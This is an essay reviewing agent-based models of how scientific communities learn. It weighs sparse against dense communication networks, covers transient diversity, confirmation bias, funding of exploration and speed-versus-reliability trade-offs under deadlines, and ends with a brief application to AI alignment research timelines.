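In Zollman's simulations, the better option succeeds 50.1 per cent of the time and the other 50 per cent. Rosenstock and colleagues reran the 2007 model with success rates for the better option between 50.1 and 70 per cent, one to several thousand trials per agent per round, and communities of 4 to 100 members. They compared the cycle with the complete network and ran each setting at least 10,000 times.

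With ten agents and 1,000 trials a round, the cycle's advantage was under two percentage points when the better option succeeded 51 per cent of the time. At 52.5 per cent and above, the advantage was zero, because both networks found the better option almost every time.

Misleading results, which a sparse network guards against, become rare as the gap between the options widens. An agent's trials count against the new option if fewer than half of them succeed. If five of the ten agents are using it, a complete network pools their 5,000 trials. The chances of a misleading round are then roughly:

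| Success rate of the new option | One agent's 1,000 trials count against it | Five agents' 5,000 trials count against it |
|---|---|---|
| 50.1 per cent | 46 per cent | 44 per cent |
| 51 per cent | 25 per cent | 8 per cent |
| 52.5 per cent | 5 per cent | 0.02 per cent |

When the better option succeeds 52.5 per cent of the time, the members of a complete network rarely see results that make it look worse, so arranging them in a cycle does little to protect them from misleading evidence.

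Smaller samples mislead more often, and the cycle's advantage grew when each agent ran fewer trials per round. In this model, a problem's difficulty depends roughly on the gap between the options times the square root of the number of trials. Zollman's gap of 0.1 percentage points with 1,000 trials is therefore about as hard as a gap of one point with ten trials. Suppose one drug cures 55 per cent of patients and its rival cures 50. If each of ten doctors reports on 40 patients a round, the cycle's advantage should be under two points, and it should disappear at about 250 patients each.

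The advantage also shrank in large communities. With Zollman's original gap and sample size, a complete network of 100 agents settled on the better option in 99.12 per cent of runs and a cycle of 100 in all of them. Rosenstock and colleagues attribute this to the amount of data a large community collects, but the agents' starting beliefs seem to explain most of it. In a complete network everyone sees the same results, so the last agent to drop the better option is the one who began most confident in it. If her starting odds are nine to one, the evidence has to count against that option by a factor of nine before she stops, and the chance of this ever happening is at most one in nine.

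Suppose N agents draw their starting beliefs uniformly at random between 0 and 1. Averaging over the possible starting beliefs of the most confident agent gives a failure rate of at most 1/(N − 1), which is 20 per cent for six agents, 11 per cent for ten and 1 per cent for a hundred. In simulations, the rate for a hundred agents was 0.88 per cent. A large field almost always includes someone confident enough to persist through an ordinary run of unlucky results, so fragmenting the field to shield her from them gains little.

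Rosenstock and colleagues found no detectable difference in accuracy between the two networks over most of the range they tried. However, they never found the complete network more accurate, and they allow that the sparser one may have an advantage too small to detect. In this model, cutting links slows research but never appears to make it less accurate.

Fragmentation has an advantage when researchers are few, their samples are small and the theories are close in quality, which is also when each researcher has the least evidence. Rosenstock and colleagues find it strange to tell such researchers to share less of their evidence. They would prefer that researchers demand more data before giving up a theory, which also prevents hasty agreement and wastes no evidence.

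### Results that change with the model

Sceptics can also point out that the benefit of few links depends on how the modeller represents research. Rosenstock and colleagues cite a variant by Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner in which some agents are biased and try only to persuade others of their view. In that model, better-connected communities were more successful.

Grim, Singer and colleagues, in *Scientific Networks on Data Landscapes*, placed fifty researchers on a line of possible hypotheses, such as doses of a drug. Each hypothesis has a score, such as the share of patients who recover. The scores form a broad hump, which peaks at 0.85, and a narrow spike, which reaches 0.95. In each round, a researcher compares her score with those of the researchers she is linked to. If any of them has a higher score, she moves halfway towards the highest-scoring hypothesis among them, with a small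 random error. A run succeeds if anyone reaches the part of the spike that is higher than the hump.

The ring (Zollman's cycle) and a ring with a few random shortcuts were the most successful networks at every level of difficulty, and the complete network was the least successful. On a moderately hard problem, the ring succeeded in over 70 per cent of runs and the complete network in little more than 20 per cent. This supports Zollman, even with fifty researchers, a size at which his own model gives sparse networks only a small advantage.

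In Grim and colleagues' model, the differences between networks narrow as the problem gets harder, whereas in Zollman's model they grow. The models differ in what makes a problem hard. Zollman's agents struggle to tell two known options apart, while Grim and colleagues' researchers struggle to find the best option at all.

The number of links did not determine the ranking either. In a hub network, everyone else is linked only to one central person. With fifty researchers that makes 49 links, one fewer than in the ring, yet the hub did clearly worse. When Grim and colleagues moved the spike to the middle of the line without changing the measured difficulty, the lattice (a grid in which each researcher has four neighbours) overtook the wheel, and the wheel overtook the hub. A researcher near one end who moved halfway towards a colleague near the other end now landed close to the spike. The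 ranking therefore depends on where the spike is, which nobody choosing a communication network for a real field could know.

Researchers also answer criticism, which agents in a bandit model can't do. *Epistemic Effects of Scientific Interaction* (Borg, Frey and colleagues, 2018) models this with three rival theories, each a tree of 85 arguments. An argument in one theory may attack an argument in another, and the attacked theory can recover if it contains an argument that attacks the attacker. The best theory contains a defense against every attack, but the agents have to find those defenses.

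An agent needs about thirty simulated working days to explore one argument fully. Each week she counts how many arguments each theory can defend, given what she knows, and she eventually switches theories if her own stays well behind. She shares everything with a group of up to five colleagues. On Fridays she may also exchange recent findings with someone from another group, and receiving them takes up her day. Borg and colleagues set the weekly chance of such an exchange at 30, 50 or 100 per cent.

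More exchange made little difference in communities of up to twenty agents. In communities of thirty or more, it raised the chance that everyone ended up on the best theory. It also raised the chance that no rival had more supporters than the best theory, a test that a pluralist could accept. Sharing was particularly useful when one rival was almost as good as the best theory. Borg and colleagues found no Zollman effect. Agents who kept quiet about attacks on their own theory did clearly worse than those who reported them.

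One likely reason for the difference is that an agent who explores an argument in this model also discovers which arguments in other theories it attacks. Work on a popular theory therefore gives evidence about an unpopular one, whereas Zollman assumes it does not. But even the agents who communicate most hear from about one outsider a week, and only about that person's recent work, so Borg and colleagues never tested anything like a complete network. Their result is good evidence that groups of five benefit from regular contact with other groups, but weaker evidence that all researchers should read all of each other's work.

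Angere and Olsson (2017), in *Publish Late, Publish Rarely!*, suspected that dense networks do badly because of what people send through them. In their model, up to 25 inquirers each investigate whether a claim is true, with results that are right 55 per cent of the time on average, and tell their contacts whether they think it is true or false. When communication was unrestricted, inquirers in a fully connected group gained, on average, about a fifth as much confidence in the truth as inquirers who never communicated.

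The inquirers in this model treat a repeated opinion as new evidence. If most of them start slightly on the wrong side, their messages can persuade the rest, and some then decide that their own investigations must be unreliable. Angere and Olsson next allowed people to repeat a claim to a contact only after investigating again and finding new support for it. Under this rule, adding links never reduced the average gain, but the majority was still most likely to be right with little or no communication. Many links are safer when people pass on evidence instead of opinions, but Angere and Olsson give no reason to think that more links always help a group that decides by vote.

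### When division causes slow progress

Sociology and psychology have more rival schools than physics, and many people think these two fields progress more slowly. Balietti, Mäs and Helbing (2015) consider three explanations in *On Disciplinary Fragmentation and Scientific Progress*. The schools may slow progress, a lack of progress may keep the schools apart, or something else may cause both.

They simulated 100 scientists on a plane, with the true answer to a research question at the centre. A scientist has a view, which is her position, and an approach, which is the direction and speed of her movement. In simplified form,

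change in view = (truth − view)/τ + approach + noise

The first term is the pull of the evidence, which weakens as τ increases. Scientists also average their approaches with those of colleagues whose views lie within a certain distance, called the influence radius.

The equation shows why small schools do badly. Without noise, a scientist working alone stops where the pull of the truth cancels her approach, at a distance of τ times her speed. When several scientists average their random approaches, these partly cancel, and the average shrinks by a factor of about the square root of their number. A school of four therefore stops about half as far from the truth as a lone scientist, and a school of a hundred about a tenth as far.

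In the first experiment, Balietti and colleagues varied the strength of the evidence, the influence between scientists and the noise. The scientists started in a square of side 1. When the influence radius was at least 0.15, they nearly always reached a consensus close to the truth within 2,000 steps. With a smaller radius, they split into schools that were much further from the truth. Very weak influence increased the fragmentation. At a radius of 0.03, the average number of schools rose from 15.9 to 30.2 when the weight scientists gave their colleagues' approaches fell from 0.1 to 0.01.

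The second experiment tested whether fragmentation slows progress or a lack of progress causes fragmentation. Balietti and colleagues started the scientists in between one and fifteen schools, at a chosen distance from the truth, and measured how long it took for three quarters of them to get close to it. The scientists took longer when they started in more schools, especially when the influence radius was small. The researchers then varied how far from the truth the schools began, which hardly affected the number of schools that remained when half the scientists had got close to it. They concluded that fragmentation slows progress, but that a lack of progress does not cause fragmentation. In a separate statistical analysis, 92 per cent of the effect of the influence radius on progress came through the number of schools, or about 70 per cent when the larger radii were left out.

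This is the most direct evidence for the sceptics, but it comes from a model in which agreeing too early can do little harm. Every scientist in the model is always drawn towards the truth, whatever she is working on, and more strongly the further away she is. Like the astronomers who all watch the same exploding stars, scientists keep receiving evidence even if they abandon a theory, so the danger that worried Zollman never arises. Balietti and colleagues also assume that each question has a single answer, and admit that testing their conclusion on real disciplines would be very hard because nobody has a good measure of progress.

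The small influence radius still deserves attention, because it represents people who ignore views that differ much from their own and because it made the schools so harmful in both experiments. In *Scientific Polarization*, Cailin O'Connor and James Weatherall study a milder form of this habit in a model much closer to Zollman's. Their agents also choose between an old and a new treatment, share the same aims and have access to the same evidence. The only change is that the more an agent's belief differs from a colleague's, the less certain she is about that colleague's results.

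This is enough to split a community permanently. Some agents start out doubting the new treatment and others favouring it. Those who use it get good results and become more confident, which widens the gap between them and the doubters. The doubters therefore give these results less and less weight, and because they use only the old treatment, they get no evidence of their own about the new one. Eventually one group is nearly certain that the new treatment is better, and the other no longer believes anything the first group reports. This usually makes the community's beliefs less accurate.

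O'Connor and Weatherall contrast this with an earlier model by Rainer Hegselmann and Ulrich Krause, in which agents average their opinions with those of agents who hold similar views. If every agent in that model is drawn even slightly towards the truth, they all eventually reach it. O'Connor and Weatherall's agents can stay divided because one group has stopped doing the experiments that would correct it.

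O'Connor and Weatherall's real example is Lyme disease, an infection spread by ticks. Doctors disagree about whether it can persist after a short course of antibiotics, and whether long courses help. Both camps treat patients and read the same articles, and most people on either side seem to want the patients to get better. Yet most physicians regard those who prescribe long courses as quacks, and those who prescribe them think their opponents are influenced by industry. O'Connor and Weatherall show that their mechanism could produce a dispute like this among people who want the truth, but not that it caused this one.

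More communication would not end this kind of division. *Conformity in Scientific Networks* describes the polarisation as arising regardless of network structure. *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization* (2018) applies the same rule of distrust, in a complete network, to agents who hold several beliefs and judge a colleague by more than one of them.

Distrust is also a problem for anyone who wants to keep groups apart temporarily. A sparse network does well in Zollman's model because agents accept good evidence whenever it arrives. But two groups that have worked separately for years may be very confident in opposite conclusions, like the polarised agents in O'Connor and Weatherall's model. If each group then discounts the other's findings, reconnecting them will not produce the agreement that is supposed to follow. None of the simulations discussed here starts with separate groups and lets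 distrust grow between them, so how often this would happen is unknown.

### Is new research the hard case?

Zollman's defenders can accept all of Rosenstock and colleagues' figures and still argue that fragmentation keeps its advantage in new research, because a new field often has a dozen groups, small samples and theories that nobody can yet tell apart. Rosenstock and colleagues admit that they don't know which model settings match which real communities. They conclude only that people should be less confident that the effect is common, and they mention two laboratory experiments that offer some support for the effect.

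How much the effect matters also depends on why a problem is hard. If two treatments cure 50.1 and 50 per cent of patients, choosing the wrong one means one fewer cure per thousand patients. A network that raised the chance of choosing correctly by ten percentage points would cure one more patient in ten thousand. If the rates are 60 and 50 per cent, and the problem is hard only because each doctor sees very few patients, the same ten points would cure one more in a hundred. The objection that fewer links help only when little is at stake therefore applies when a problem is hard because the gap is small, but not when it is hard because the samples are small. The objection is also weaker for theories than for drugs, because a theory that is barely ahead today may be far ahead after twenty years of work.

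All of these models simplify, including the sceptics'. Frey and Seselja (2018), in *What Is the Epistemic Function of Highly Idealized Agent-Based Models*, argue that we cannot infer facts about actual science from simulations of this kind. Their argument counts equally against advice to cut links and against Balietti and colleagues' advice to reduce fragmentation. Borg and colleagues suggest that different models may fit different kinds of research, in which case their results need not contradict Zollman's.

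On that view, the right model depends on which assumptions hold in a given field. If evidence about a neglected theory keeps coming in, as it does for astronomers, Balietti and colleagues' model is the better guide and separate schools mostly waste time. If evidence stops when the last supporter gives up, Zollman's model is the better guide, at least for a small field with little data. Rosenstock and colleagues agree with him that a community needs transient diversity, a result that held in all the models they examined, but even in such a field they doubt that researchers have to ignore good data to get it.

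## Whether diversity requires isolation

If something other than missing data can keep rival theories alive at less expense, a field has little reason to cut its links.

### One benefit, many mechanisms

Smaldino, Moser, Pérez Velilla and colleagues (2024), in *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving*, argue that anything that prolongs the transient diversity of solutions in a group improves the solution it finally settles on, and that sparse links are one of many mechanisms that do this. They compare this with research on altruism, where biologists proposed kinship, reciprocity and several other explanations, and later realized that all of them work by making altruists meet other altruists more often than chance would.

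Some mechanisms widen the search without slowing the spread of information. In a model by Lu Hong and Scott Page, team members take turns improving the best solution found so far. A team of average problem solvers who search in different ways can beat a team of the best individuals. The first team's diversity lies in how its members search, and none of them is isolated.

Smaldino and colleagues find the same pattern in bandit models, rugged landscapes, models of how firms learn, and models in which inventions combine, so the benefit is unlikely to be specific to Zollman's model. But in all these models the members cooperate and agree on how good each solution is.

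Taken literally, the claim that any such mechanism helps is too strong. Zollman's very stubborn agents did badly in a cycle network, and O'Connor and Weatherall's distrustful agents could stay divided permanently. Smaldino and colleagues grant that the mechanisms' benefits may not be additive, and they require the diversity to end before it prevents agreement. This requirement makes the principle easier to defend but harder to apply, because nobody can easily tell in advance whether a given amount of stubbornness will delay consensus or prevent it. Every mechanism they list also takes time, but they judge the mechanisms only by the quality of the final solution.

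If the benefit comes from diversity itself, a field can choose the mechanism that produces diversity with the least harm. Wu and O'Connor compare the mechanisms on this basis.

### Making researchers harder to persuade

Sparse links keep discouraging results from some of the people who would drop an approach because of them, but they also keep useful data from everyone. To reduce contact on purpose, a field would have to hold fewer conferences, slow down its journals or stop paying for travel. Wu and O'Connor advise against this. Reducing contact gains little when the problem is easy, and people often don't know how hard their problem is. Too much separation may split the community permanently. Reducing contact also breaks the norm that academic scientists share their results.

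Stubborn researchers see all the results but respond to them slowly. James March found something similar in a model of firms, where employees gradually adopt the firm's beliefs and the firm learns from its employees. Firms ended up with more accurate beliefs when employees took longer to conform, and a mixture of fast and slow learners did better than groups made up of only one kind. But scientists who hold out against a well-supported consensus may damage public trust, and agents with a permanent bias may stop a community from ever agreeing. Wu and O'Connor would not encourage stubbornness, which is hard to change anyway, but they warn that a campaign to remove it might do harm.

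Confirmation bias is a more selective kind of stubbornness, in which people resist the evidence that doesn't fit their beliefs. Gabriel and O'Connor (2026), in *Confirmation Bias and Group Learning*, model it in groups whose members share every result. One option succeeds 50 per cent of the time and the other 49.9 per cent, and each experiment has 1,000 trials. When an agent receives a colleague's result, she works out λ, the probability that her current beliefs give to exactly that result. She then accepts the result with probability

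λ^t

where t is the strength of the bias. If λ is 0.1, she accepts the result 56 per cent of the time when t is 0.25, and 17 per cent of the time when t is 0.75. She always accepts her own results. Groups with a larger t settled on the better option more often, because agents who were using it needed more bad news before they gave it up.

The bias in this model also makes agents reject results that agree with them. With 1,000 trials there are 1,001 possible results, so each one is improbable. An agent who is sure that an option succeeds half the time gives exactly 500 successes a probability of only about 0.025. She accepts even this result, the one she most expects, only 40 per cent of the time when t is 0.25 and 6 per cent when it is 0.75. Some of the benefit probably comes from agents taking in less evidence, as they would in a sparse network. That can't explain all of it, because a version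 in which agents consider only which option a result favours gave similar findings.

The bias slows agreement. All the groups without it agreed within 10,000 rounds, while at t = 0.75 a few groups in a hundred had still not agreed after 30,000. Under a stronger form of the bias, in which agents reject every sufficiently unlikely result instead of occasionally accepting it, some groups stay divided permanently. Bergerot, Barfuss and Romanczuk's *Moderate confirmation bias enhances collective decision-making* also finds a group benefit in a different learning model. Neither result is a reason to teach scientists to reason badly, and Wu and O'Connor do not recommend it.

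Distrust between groups works in much the same way. Sina Fazelpour and Daniel Steel modelled two groups that each discount the other's results. Moderate distrust helped the whole community, but very strong distrust harmed it. Distrust based on group membership is less harmful than the distrust in O'Connor and Weatherall's model, where agents distrust those who disagree with them.

In a related model by Jingyi Wu, a dominant group ignores a marginalised group that still listens to everyone. The dominant group therefore has less evidence and spends longer testing both options. The marginalised group learns from those tests and is right more often than it would be without the prejudice, while the dominant group is right less often. Wu found a similar advantage for a small group, such as the scientists in a company, who read everyone else's results and publish none of their own. In both models,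 the group that does best sees all the evidence while others keep testing the rival options. Wu and O'Connor think the harms of ignoring marginalised researchers outweigh any benefit. They would promote those researchers' work instead, and require companies to share their findings, perhaps after a delay.

### Exploring on purpose

All these mechanisms preserve diversity by leaving some people misinformed or unmoved. This is necessary if researchers always work on whatever looks best to them, but *Conservatism and the Scientific State of Nature* (Kummerfeld and Zollman, 2016) drops that assumption. Its agents usually choose the option they think is better, but with a small probability ε they try the one they think is worse.

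Zollman's four doctors all abandoned the better treatment after two unlucky trials. D, who doubted it least, put the odds that it was better at 0.86 to 1. Suppose that each doctor still uses it in one round out of twenty and everyone sees the results. A new result then arrives about every five rounds. Since 60 per cent of results are good, it takes five results on average for the good results to outnumber the bad by one, which is enough to raise D's odds above 1. So she returns to the better treatment after about 25 rounds. If she saw only her own trials, she would need about 100.

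More links therefore help these doctors, because they never stop testing and each extra link brings them more data. In Kummerfeld and Zollman's simulations, complete networks overtake cycles once ε is high enough. Smaldino and colleagues cite studies beyond bandit models in which well-connected groups also do better than sparse ones if something else keeps them diverse.

Researchers have little reason to explore. Suppose an experiment on the less favoured option would set the researcher back 4 units in lost time and reputation, and its result is worth 1 unit to each person who sees it, including her. Nobody will do the experiment for her own benefit. In a complete network of ten, everyone sees the result, so the community would gain 6 units overall. In a cycle, only the researcher and her two neighbours see it, so the community would lose 1 unit. Better communication therefore makes exploration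 more valuable to the field, but gives the individual researcher no more reason to do it.

Exploration resembles what economists call a public good, because everyone who sees the result benefits whether or not they helped produce it. A community left to itself therefore explores too little. Kummerfeld and Zollman infer that institutions should not assume scientists do best when left alone, and that encouraging unpopular, risky work would improve the results in some situations.

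Exploring also means sometimes using worse options. If one treatment cures 60 per cent of patients and the other 50, a doctor who gives the worse treatment to 5 per cent of her patients loses one cure per 200 patients. She can reduce this loss by exploring less as evidence accumulates. Ethics also limits exploration, because doctors may enrol patients in a trial only if they are unsure which treatment is better. A doctor who is convinced that one is worse therefore cannot ethically test it. Wu and O'Connor suggest that funders support doctors who honestly disagree, each testing the treatment she prefers. In medicine, then, exploration may still depend on differences of belief, which sharing results tends to reduce.

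### When shared evidence crowds everyone together

*The Shared Discovery Paradox* (Nakajima, 2026) separates the effect of sharing information from the effect of acting on it in the same way. One of sixteen boxes contains a prize. Eight searchers each receive a private clue, which names the right box with probability 0.2 and otherwise names a wrong box at random. Each searcher then opens one box.

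| How the searchers choose | Different boxes opened, on average | Chance that someone finds the prize |
|---|---|---|
| Each follows her own clue | 6.2 | 0.83 |
| They pool the clues and all open the likeliest box | 1 | 0.38 |
| They pool the clues and choose separately, and those who find the prize split it | 2.7 | 0.60 |
| A coordinator pools the clues and assigns the eight likeliest boxes | 8 | 0.86 |
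| A coordinator without clues assigns eight different boxes | 8 | 0.50 |

Pooling the clues almost doubles the accuracy of the best single guess, from 0.20 to 0.38. Yet if everyone acts on that guess, the group is less than half as likely to find the prize as when nobody shares anything. It even does worse than eight people sent to different boxes with no clues. Nakajima advises sharing the evidence but diversifying the actions.

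The table supports that advice, but it also shows that isolation can work well. The coordinator beats the isolated searchers by less than three percentage points, even though she has all the clues and can tell everyone what to do. Her advantage is much larger when the clues are not independent. If each searcher has an 80 per cent chance of repeating one common clue, the isolated searchers find the prize 42 per cent of the time, against 66 per cent for the coordinator's team. So keeping researchers apart helps less if they have all learned from the same textbook.

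Nakajima calculates these figures exactly, but the model is very simple, and the searchers act only once. If they could continue, those who share everything would open the next most likely box, and then the next. After eight rounds they would have opened the same eight boxes as the coordinator's team, with the same chance of success. In this model, crowding therefore slows the search. It would cause a permanent mistake only if people could wrongly conclude that a good option is bad, as they can in Zollman's model.

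The third row of the table tests whether credit can replace the coordinator. Unlike Kitcher's prize-seekers, Nakajima's searchers choose at the same time without knowing which boxes the others are choosing, and many choose the same few.

Nakajima also considers a rule that rewards a searcher only if she alone opened the right box. Under this rule, the searchers cover the eight most likely boxes in every stable arrangement where each commits to one box, because each searcher's reward equals what the group would lose without her. The priority rule is a partial version of this, since it gives most of the credit to whoever is first. But a real field could hardly adopt Nakajima's rule in full, because two laboratories that made the same discovery would both get nothing.

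### Funders, and what is left for isolation

Wu and O'Connor favour using funding bodies to sustain rival theories, because funders can pay for exploration without hiding results or relying on anyone's bad reasoning. Funders would give most of the money to the most promising theories and a smaller part to the others. In a field of forty laboratories, exploring 5 per cent of the time could mean that two laboratories work only on the less promising theories. Those two would need long-term grants, and probably some extra reward, because they are less likely to make a discovery that earns credit. This arrangement suits fields in which equipment and training make it hard to switch theories.

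Funding rival approaches requires somebody to decide which ones deserve the money, and experts often disagree. Wu and O'Connor suggest weighted lotteries, in which favoured proposals have a better chance but others can still win. Public funders also control only part of the research. Businesses pay for 72 per cent of research and development in the United States and may have little interest in exploring for everyone's benefit.

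A funder can also make the same mistake as the field. She may read the same unlucky trials as everyone else and end the grant of the last laboratory working on the better theory. In a sparse network, no one has to recognise which theory to protect, which is probably the best remaining argument for sparse networks. Fixing the share of funding for unpopular work in advance would answer most of this objection, provided that the funder keeps to that share when the evidence looks bad.

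Isolation can also make results independent, which funding doesn't do. The Event Horizon Telescope project, which produced the first image of a black hole, had four teams make images separately, with different methods, before they compared them. The images were similar, which was good evidence that they were accurate because no team could have copied another's mistake. Wu and O'Connor accept temporary isolation of this kind. The teams were not maintaining rival theories, and they shared everything once each had an answer.

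## Speed against reliability when there is a deadline

Stubbornness, isolation and money for unpopular theories all keep rival theories alive by delaying agreement. The delay may do little harm if people can wait for the answer, but sometimes a field has to act by a deadline, as doctors do in an epidemic. It then matters how much longer the more reliable arrangement takes and how likely the deadline is to come first.

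### How much slower sparse networks are

Zollman's fastest networks were dense, unlike his sparse, reliable ones. Two of the five fastest were complete, and the other three lacked only one, two or three links. Among networks of six, a small gain in reliability sometimes took a lot more time. Success rates differed by at most ten percentage points, but average times ranged from roughly 200 to 1,400 rounds.

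Adding members made complete networks faster, because everyone gets more data in each round, and cycles slower, because good news has to pass through more people, one neighbour at a time.

Rosenstock and colleagues found that, in communities of 100, the complete network was right in 99.12 per cent of runs and the cycle in all of them. The complete network settled after 20 rounds on average and the cycle after 1,977, so the cycle took about a hundred times as long to avoid an error that the complete network made in less than 1 per cent of runs.

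Rosenstock and colleagues also found that having fewer links helped more in settings where communities took longer to agree. A field therefore has the most to gain from cutting links on the problems where agreement already takes longest.

### When the wait is worth it

Suppose the better option is worth something only if the community settles on it before a deadline, which arrives in each round with the same small probability h. The chance that it has not arrived after T rounds is (1 − h)^T, or very nearly e^(−hT). A network with reliability r therefore succeeds in time with a probability of about r·e^(−hT). If the faster network has reliability r₁ and takes T₁ rounds, and the slower one has r₂ and T₂, the slower one is better when

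h < ln(r₂/r₁) / (T₂ − T₁)

For the communities of 100, this is ln(1/0.9912)/1,957, or about 4.5 in a million. A deadline with that probability of arriving in each round would take about 221,000 rounds on average. If a round lasts a week, that is more than 4,000 years, and hardly any field could be confident of having that long.

The formula uses average times, although some runs take much longer than others. This makes almost no difference when h is very small, because the chance that the deadline interrupts a run is then close to h times the run's length, so the average chance depends only on the average length. When h is larger, the formula somewhat underrates a network whose times vary a lot, because a run shorter than average raises e^(−hT) by more than a run longer than average by the same amount lowers it.

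Waiting for a slower network is easier to justify in small communities with hard problems, where reliability differs more. In a rough example based on the extremes of Zollman's six-member networks, one network succeeds 80 per cent of the time in 200 rounds and another succeeds 90 per cent of the time in 1,400. The slower one is better when h is below ln(0.9/0.8)/1,200, or about 1 in 10,000. That limit is more than twenty times the one for the larger communities, but it still requires the deadline to be more than about 10,000 rounds away on average, or nearly 200 years if each round takes a week.

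The extra time has no benefit when the old treatment is better, since every network then ends up with it. If new treatments were better half the time, and the two networks took as long as before, the limit would fall to about 1 in 22,000.

### Early leads and late leads

This calculation counts a community that has not settled by the deadline as a complete failure, which is often too harsh, since people can use the best method they have so far. David Lazer and Allan Friedman's 2007 simulation is more useful here because it tracks the quality of a group's solutions over time. Its agents search a problem space with many local optima. They copy the best solution among their contacts, and try small changes of their own when they find nothing better to copy. Fully connected groups led early because a good solution reached everyone at once. Agents on a sparse lattice did better in the long run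 because they had not all converged on the same local optimum.

The point at which the curves cross depends on the landscape, how fast agents copy, and what people want from the solutions. In an invented example with curves of the shape Lazer and Friedman found, a dense group's quality after t rounds is 0.9(1 − e^(−t/5)) and a sparse group's is 1 − e^(−t/20). After five rounds the dense group is at 0.57 and the sparse group at 0.22, and the curves cross at round 46. If the deadline is known, the sparse group is better for any deadline after round 46.

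If the deadline is equally likely to arrive in any round, the sparse group is better only when the average wait is more than 130 rounds, because many deadlines arrive before it has caught up. If people benefit from the current solution in every round, as patients do from the current treatment, the sparse group's total benefit overtakes the dense group's only after 155 rounds. Someone who looks only at the round where the two curves cross will therefore choose the sparse group too readily.

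The curves may not cross if agents copy differently. Barkoczi and Galesic (2016), in *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, simulated groups of 100 agents for 200 steps on ten networks. Each solution was a string of fifteen digits. In the complex version, each digit's contribution to the score depended on seven others, so there were many separate peaks. In each step, an agent looked at the solutions of a few contacts, usually three, and considered either the best or the most common one, depending on the rule being tested. The agent adopted that solution if it scored higher than the agent's current one. Otherwise, the agent changed one digit of its current solution and kept the change if it raised the score.

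Sparser networks did better in the long run when agents copied the best solution, as in Lazer and Friedman's model, but denser networks did better when agents copied the most common one. Copying the best solution gave better results early on, but the whole group soon settled on one mediocre solution. Copying the most common solution spread good ideas more slowly and kept several in use, so the agents went on exploring and ended up with better results in all ten networks. Barkoczi and Galesic infer that groups do badly when their network and their copying rule both encourage exploration, or both discourage it.

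The best long-run combination in their study was therefore a dense network whose members copied what was common. A group with plenty of time could keep all its links if its members could be persuaded to stop imitating the current leader. A group with very little time would do best to imitate the leader.

This result doesn't justify following the majority in science, because Barkoczi and Galesic's agents can tell immediately whether a popular solution is better than their own, and they adopt it only if it is. A researcher who joins the most popular approach in her field may not know for ten years whether it is better than the alternatives.

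### Time spent reading

These models assume that hearing about other people's work takes no time, but reading takes time that researchers could spend on discoveries. Nunn, Horner and colleagues (2026) model the choice between reading and making discoveries in *Balancing innovation and assimilation in research communities*. Each researcher has a whole-number level of knowledge. Once per unit of time on average, she either innovates, which raises her level by one, or reads a colleague's work, which raises her to the colleague's level if it is higher.

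In one version, everyone always knows who is ahead. Researchers at the front innovate and all the others read the work of someone at the front. With N researchers, the front advances at a speed of about

√(2N/π)

This is about 8 levels per unit of time for 100 researchers and 16 for 400, so four times as many people make a field only twice as fast. The reason is that almost everybody is catching up. With 100 researchers, only about 8 actions in 100 are innovations. (Nunn and colleagues print a formula that gives 11, which does not fit their own result for the speed.)

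In the other version, nobody knows who is ahead, and each researcher innovates a fixed share of the time and otherwise reads someone at random. The model's formulas give a best share of about 95 per cent for two researchers and about 72 per cent for a very large community. At that share, the large community advances only about 1.44 levels per unit of time, compared with 1 for a researcher who works alone and never reads.

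With 100 researchers, the field is more than five times as fast when they know whose work to read as it could ever be when they read at random. Good surveys and honest reviews may therefore help a field with a deadline more than extra conferences would.

Nunn and colleagues' model deals only with speed. Every innovation is a real advance along a single line, so the community can't settle on a false theory and gains nothing from diversity. They don't establish how fast knowledge advances on most networks, so the model gives no direct comparison between a cycle and a complete network.

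### Working apart first and connecting later

In a cycle, much of the time goes into spreading a result that some members already have. A good theory is most at risk early on, so it might help to start with few links and add more once each group has enough evidence to withstand a run of unlucky results.

If a community of 100 could match the cycle's perfect record by working in a sparse network for only 20 extra rounds and then connecting fully, the wait would be worthwhile for any h below about 4.4 in 10,000. This is almost a hundred times the limit for a permanent cycle. But the 20 rounds are made up to illustrate the possible benefit, and none of the simulations described so far tests such a switch in a bandit model.

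The best evidence for varying contact over time comes from an experiment with people. Bernstein, Shore and Lazer (2018), in *How intermittent breaks in interaction improve collective intelligence*, asked groups of three to find the shortest route through 25 cities. Each person made one attempt in each of 17 rounds. In some groups, members saw each other's routes in every round. In others they saw them every third round, and in the rest they never did.

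| Contact | Groups that found the shortest route | Different routes tried per group |
|---|---|---|
| Every round | 33.3 per cent | 21.4 |
| Every third round | 48.3 per cent | 27.5 |
| Never | 44.1 per cent | 30.5 |

Occasional contact did better than constant contact, and that difference is unlikely to be chance, but the difference between occasional contact and none easily could be. Groups with occasional contact also had average routes as good as those of the constantly connected groups and better than those of the isolated ones. These averages cover all 17 rounds, so the breaks did not obviously slow the groups down. Even people who already had the best route in their group improved most in the rounds after a break, when they could see different, worse routes and borrow parts of them.

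The advantage disappeared when people could reload their own best route with one click. All three kinds of group found the shortest route in 38 to 39 per cent of cases, apparently because people kept returning to that saved route instead of trying new ones. This matters for research because scientists can nearly always go back to their own earlier work.

*Collective minds* describes a laboratory experiment by Derex and Boyd in which six people tried to discover chemical compounds in a virtual set-up. Three pairs who exchanged members twice reached more advanced compounds than six people who worked together throughout. This too supports alternating between separation and contact, which is a different schedule from one long separation followed by full connection.

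Bernstein and colleagues mention an older finding that people who share ideas early in a brainstorming session come up with fewer and worse ones, which fits the idea of starting apart. But some joint work may be useful from the start. *Copy or collaborate?* (Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson, 2025) models groups whose members can work on a problem together as well as copy one another. Groups that only copied often did worse than people working alone. Highly connected networks were best when members mostly collaborated, and they did well on both counts if members collaborated first and copied later. On this account, a new field could have many links from the beginning as long as its members put off copying whoever is ahead.

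### Short and long timelines in AI alignment

AI alignment may have a deadline of this kind. Some people in the field expect AI systems to become so capable that nobody could correct a serious mistake in how they were built. Forecasts made in 2026 of when AI will reach very advanced abilities differ widely, so forecasters applying the deadline rule would accept very different delays.

The rule is easier to apply if h is converted to a median, the time within which the deadline has a 50% chance of arriving. The longest delay worth accepting is then the median multiplied by ln(r₂/r₁)/ln 2.

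| Deadline as likely as not within | Longest delay worth accepting to go from 80 to 90 per cent reliability | Longest delay worth accepting to go from 99.12 to 100 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 4 months | 9 days |
| 10 years | 20 months | 7 weeks |
| 25 years | 4 years | 4 months |

People who disagree about whether alignment researchers should publish everything immediately may therefore agree about how communities learn and disagree only about when the deadline is. People can probably choose between ways of organising alignment research less precisely than the table suggests, because nobody has measured how reliable each one is.

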